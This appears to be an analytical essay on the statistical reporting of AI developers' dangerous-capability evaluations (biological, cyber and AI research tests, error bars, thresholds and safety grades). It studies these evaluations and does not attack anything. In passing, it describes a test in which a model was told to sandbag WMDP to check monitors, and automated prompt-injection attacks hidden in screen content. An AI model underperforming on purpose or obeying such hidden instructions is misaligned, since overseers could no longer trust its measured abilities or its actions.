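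Readers who compare reports need to know how each evaluator counted refusals. OpenAI and SecureBio both gave Astra SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI reports 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes, while SecureBio reports 57.8% with refusals excluded. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's result gives about 60%. The remaining 2.4-point gap is smaller than the normal variation between two runs if success rates are evenly spread. The two evaluators' results therefore seem to agree, although a reader who saw only 57.8% and 63.11% might think they differ.

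### Ruling out the higher biological threshold

OpenAI uses four further tests for "Critical" biological capability, which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. These are the most important negative results, but readers can check much more about some of them than others.

One test shows the model 5,000 examples with their results, then asks it to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory measurements, below the threshold of 0.600. If the variants are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.57, so chance in the choice of variants does not explain why the score fell below the threshold. Many variants probably resemble one another, which would widen the interval, and OpenAI's text does not cover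 variation between runs. Still, 1,100 variants are enough for a useful first check.

Another test has the model predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells with 35 different mammalian receptors. Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls this a composite score but doesn't explain in the text how it combines the parts or state how many measurements it withheld from the model, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Both scores are far below the threshold, which is reassuring about performance on this dataset, but three viruses are a weak basis for a claim about coronaviruses in general.

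### Counts in the cyber tests

OpenAI reports raw counts by category for Sandbox Bench, in which the model attacks software similar to some of OpenAI's own systems. Astra broke into four of five runtimes (software that executes code), five of 14 programs that read files, and one of three network proxies. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into only one target, a runtime.

These counts allow a paired comparison even without results for each target. Sol's one success was either on a target that Astra also solved or on the single runtime that Astra failed. In the first case, nine targets were solved only by Astra and none only by Sol. In the second, ten were solved only by Astra and one only by Sol. By an exact test, two equally capable models would produce a result at least this lopsided 0.4% of the time in the first case and 1.2% in the second. This is strong evidence that Astra is better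 on these targets, provided that both models had the same number of attempts. Astra's success rate on similar targets is much less certain, with a Wilson interval of 27% to 65%.

SRE-Bench looks much larger, but its 262 files come from only 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways. If results for files from the same program had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the 262 files would count as about 35 independent tasks. The margin of error on Sol's pass@4 score of 68.7% would then grow from about 6 percentage points to about 15. OpenAI disclosed the number of programs, so readers can see this problem. It describes the pass@4 score as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which could mean either the share of files solved at least once in four attempts, the usual definition of pass@4, or the score of the best of four runs.

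Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also supplied counts. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. For a set of ten long attacks, Irregular followed good practice by reporting both the number Astra solved at least once (nine) and its average success rate (59%).

Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By the zero-success formula, seven failures put the upper bound on the success rate at about 35%, even if the challenges are independent. OpenAI's own staff then gave Astra different hardened targets, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Astra broke into both a browser and an operating-system kernel, so a reader who had relied on Irregular's seven failures would have badly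 underestimated it.

### A threshold without a test size

Both companies also test whether a model could take over the work of their own researchers, which might let AI development speed up dangerously. Their accounts of these tests have opposite gaps:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Finding real bugs in research experiments | Real engineering problems that staff have solved |
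| Number of problems | 41 | Not in text |
| Score | 78.05% | 55.8% |
| Threshold | Not in text | 85% |

A reader can work out from OpenAI's figures that Astra solved 32 of the 41 problems, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 63% to 88%. OpenAI says that the score is below its threshold for High capability but doesn't give the threshold, so the reader can't tell whether the model missed it by one problem or by eight.

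Anthropic's omission of the number of problems matters less here because the score is 29 points below the threshold. Even if the test had only ten problems, the interval around 55.8% would end at about 80%, so the score would still be clearly below 85%. The number would be essential if the score were close to the threshold. Readers still need to know why Anthropic chose 85%, since the safety claim depends on that threshold.

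### Better statistics elsewhere in the same documents

Both companies report more statistical detail for other kinds of test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, to see whether its monitors would notice. OpenAI's caption lists 400 questions, three attempts at each and 95% Wilson intervals. The only missing detail that readers need to interpret the error bars is whether OpenAI treated the 1,200 answers as independent. If it did, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points around Astra's lowered accuracy of 68.9%, but a correlation of one third between answers to the same question would raise it to about 3.4 points.

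Anthropic is similarly precise about attacks that hide malicious instructions in what the model sees on a screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic correctly says this difference can't be distinguished from noise. Two equally robust models would split seven successes at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. Since all 2,800 attempts used the same 14 scenarios, the result is weaker evidence about other scenarios than the total suggests.

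On the same page, Anthropic supports its view that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 partly with scores of 167.93 and 169.12 on an index that combines many tests. It gives no margin of error for either. For chemical and biological weapons, it says only that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests. Both companies evidently have staff who can calculate and label an interval, so lack of skill is an unlikely reason for leaving one out of a dangerous-capability result.

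### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute compiled a sheet on the dangerous-capability tests that eight companies disclosed for their 2025 models. It shows much larger differences than those between OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-choice tests of virology, laboratory skills and weapons-related knowledge; open-ended expert assessment | Three sets of hacking competitions; eight challenges on key skills |
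| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, without scope or method | General aims and approach |
| xAI, Grok 4 | WMDP's biology and chemistry questions; BioLP-Bench; a text-only virology test | WMDP's cyber questions; Cybench |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The sheet records which tests each company described, but only occasionally how many tasks those tests included. It does not show what these companies report for newer models. It also conflicts with the comparison by Reed and colleagues, who found only earlier Gemini models for comparison in Google's chart, whereas the Institute credits Google with human and expert baselines for its biological tests. The two groups may have read different documents or different versions of the same one.

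Google's next major report, on Gemini 3 Pro, seems to have been no more detailed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes it as a brief overview that often mentions a test and what Google learned from it but withholds the result. He found the same fault in several places in Anthropic's much longer report. This is one commentator's impression, not a count, but omitting a result is worse than omitting its error bar, because readers don't even get the score.

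### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Six indicators concern risk assessment. Three of these cover a company's own dangerous-capability tests: whether it tests for harmful abilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether it runs controlled trials of human uplift. The other three cover independent review, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

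Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute places OpenAI slightly ahead of the others because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. It criticises xAI for having no procedure that links a crossed threshold to a release decision.

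None of the indicator descriptions mentions the number of tasks, the number of attempts or error bars. A company could therefore get a good grade for running many tests and describing its prompts, even if it reported each result as a bare percentage. The Institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does poor work or discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

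The grades are also subject to sampling error. A panel of seven experts assigned them, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. The Institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. If five experts graded an area and their grades had a standard deviation of half a grade point, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 points, more than the difference between a C+ and a B−. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between the leading companies and those that failed, but another panel could easily have ranked the top three in a different order.

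The evidence also predates Astra and Opus 5.5, so the Index can't show whether reporting has improved since the summer. It is a guide to which companies run and disclose serious tests at all. Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for any 2026 report.

### Declared adoption: none found

No developer appears to have stated that it follows STREAM or a comparable standard for reporting test results, though SecureBio, an evaluator, has adopted AEF-1.

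STREAM may have had some influence despite the lack of a declaration. OpenAI now describes how it chose most of its thresholds, how its experts performed and which version of the model it tested, all of which are among STREAM's criteria. However, it may have published these details for other reasons, and it published some of them before STREAM existed.

OpenAI also comes close to meeting STREAM's attestation requirements. It withholds its detailed biological threat scenarios, citing Frontier Model Forum guidance on hazardous information, and says it showed them to selected outsiders for feedback and validation. STREAM would also require a statement from those outsiders, which the description of the scenarios does not include.

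### Why details are missing

Neither company explains why its descriptions omit error bars and the number of attempts, but some of the reasons they give for related decisions suggest why these statistics receive so little attention.

One reason is that tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has retired two cyber tests on which its models' scores had become too high to be useful, and it is considering doing the same with two of its four tests for High biological capability. It has also replaced two tests for the Critical threshold with three new ones, and expects to change their methods and thresholds as it learns more. An error bar adds little when a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort that OpenAI tried. But new tests have few earlier results from which to estimate how much scores vary or how strongly related tasks are correlated, so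 uncertainty is largest on the tests where developers have the least experience of measuring it.

Speed probably also matters, though neither company offers it as an excuse. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and a few days of test results. Anthropic's hub lists new Fable, Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in September 2026 and a new Haiku model at the start of October. Outside testers are short of time too. UK AISI told OpenAI that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning, and that it couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

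Haste can also produce errors. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra report, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. But time pressure explains small tests better than it explains missing error bars.

Long tasks take a lot of time and money to repeat. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Ten repetitions, one after another, would take about 17 days. OpenAI had little need to repeat the test because it had verified that the attack worked. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have had to pay for more attempts or admit that it had little evidence that Astra couldn't do the task.

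Tests with people cost even more. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because the model isn't among its most advanced. This is a sensible use of money if the automated tests can reliably show that one model is weaker than another. Anthropic says Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on all four tests, a claim that needs a margin of error.

The human studies that developers do run may be very small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. It lists no trials by six other developers. A trial with ten people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 1.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average person with AI above about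 90% of those without it. A trial this small could easily miss a smaller effect that is still dangerous.

### From thresholds to overall judgement

Developers increasingly rely on expert opinion instead of a score, which may be the change that matters most. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes its threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats recent models as if they do. It doesn't need a precise measurement because it applies the safeguards either way.

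The judgement is harder for novel weapons. Anthropic concludes that its models remain below this threshold, but in its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who worked with the model. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that a user without relevant expertise would miss.

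MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, highlights this dependence on tests that need many hours of human work. According to MCNAIR, the newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold, which involves designing RNA sequences, dates from the May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since judged several stronger models against the same threshold.

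Developers can also change the wording of a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic once asked whether a model could significantly help people who want to make novel weapons, and now asks whether it could replace scarce human experts. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and criticises Anthropic for calling the change a clarification in its system card, although the company calls it a revision in its own policy. If he is right, a model could move from above the threshold to below it without any change in its scores, and confidence intervals on those scores would not show the change in threshold.

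There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement, because experts can notice that a model's plan is unoriginal or that its sources are wrong, which a multiple-choice test would miss. OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra's hacking ability also came from expert-led work. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their thresholds measurable.

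Even without a numerical threshold, developers could report how many experts judged a model, how long each one spent with it, whether they reached their views independently and how many disagreed with the conclusion. Suppose five independent experts all decided that a model could not replace a specialist. By the zero-success formula, as many as 45% of similar experts might still disagree. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 omits the number of experts.
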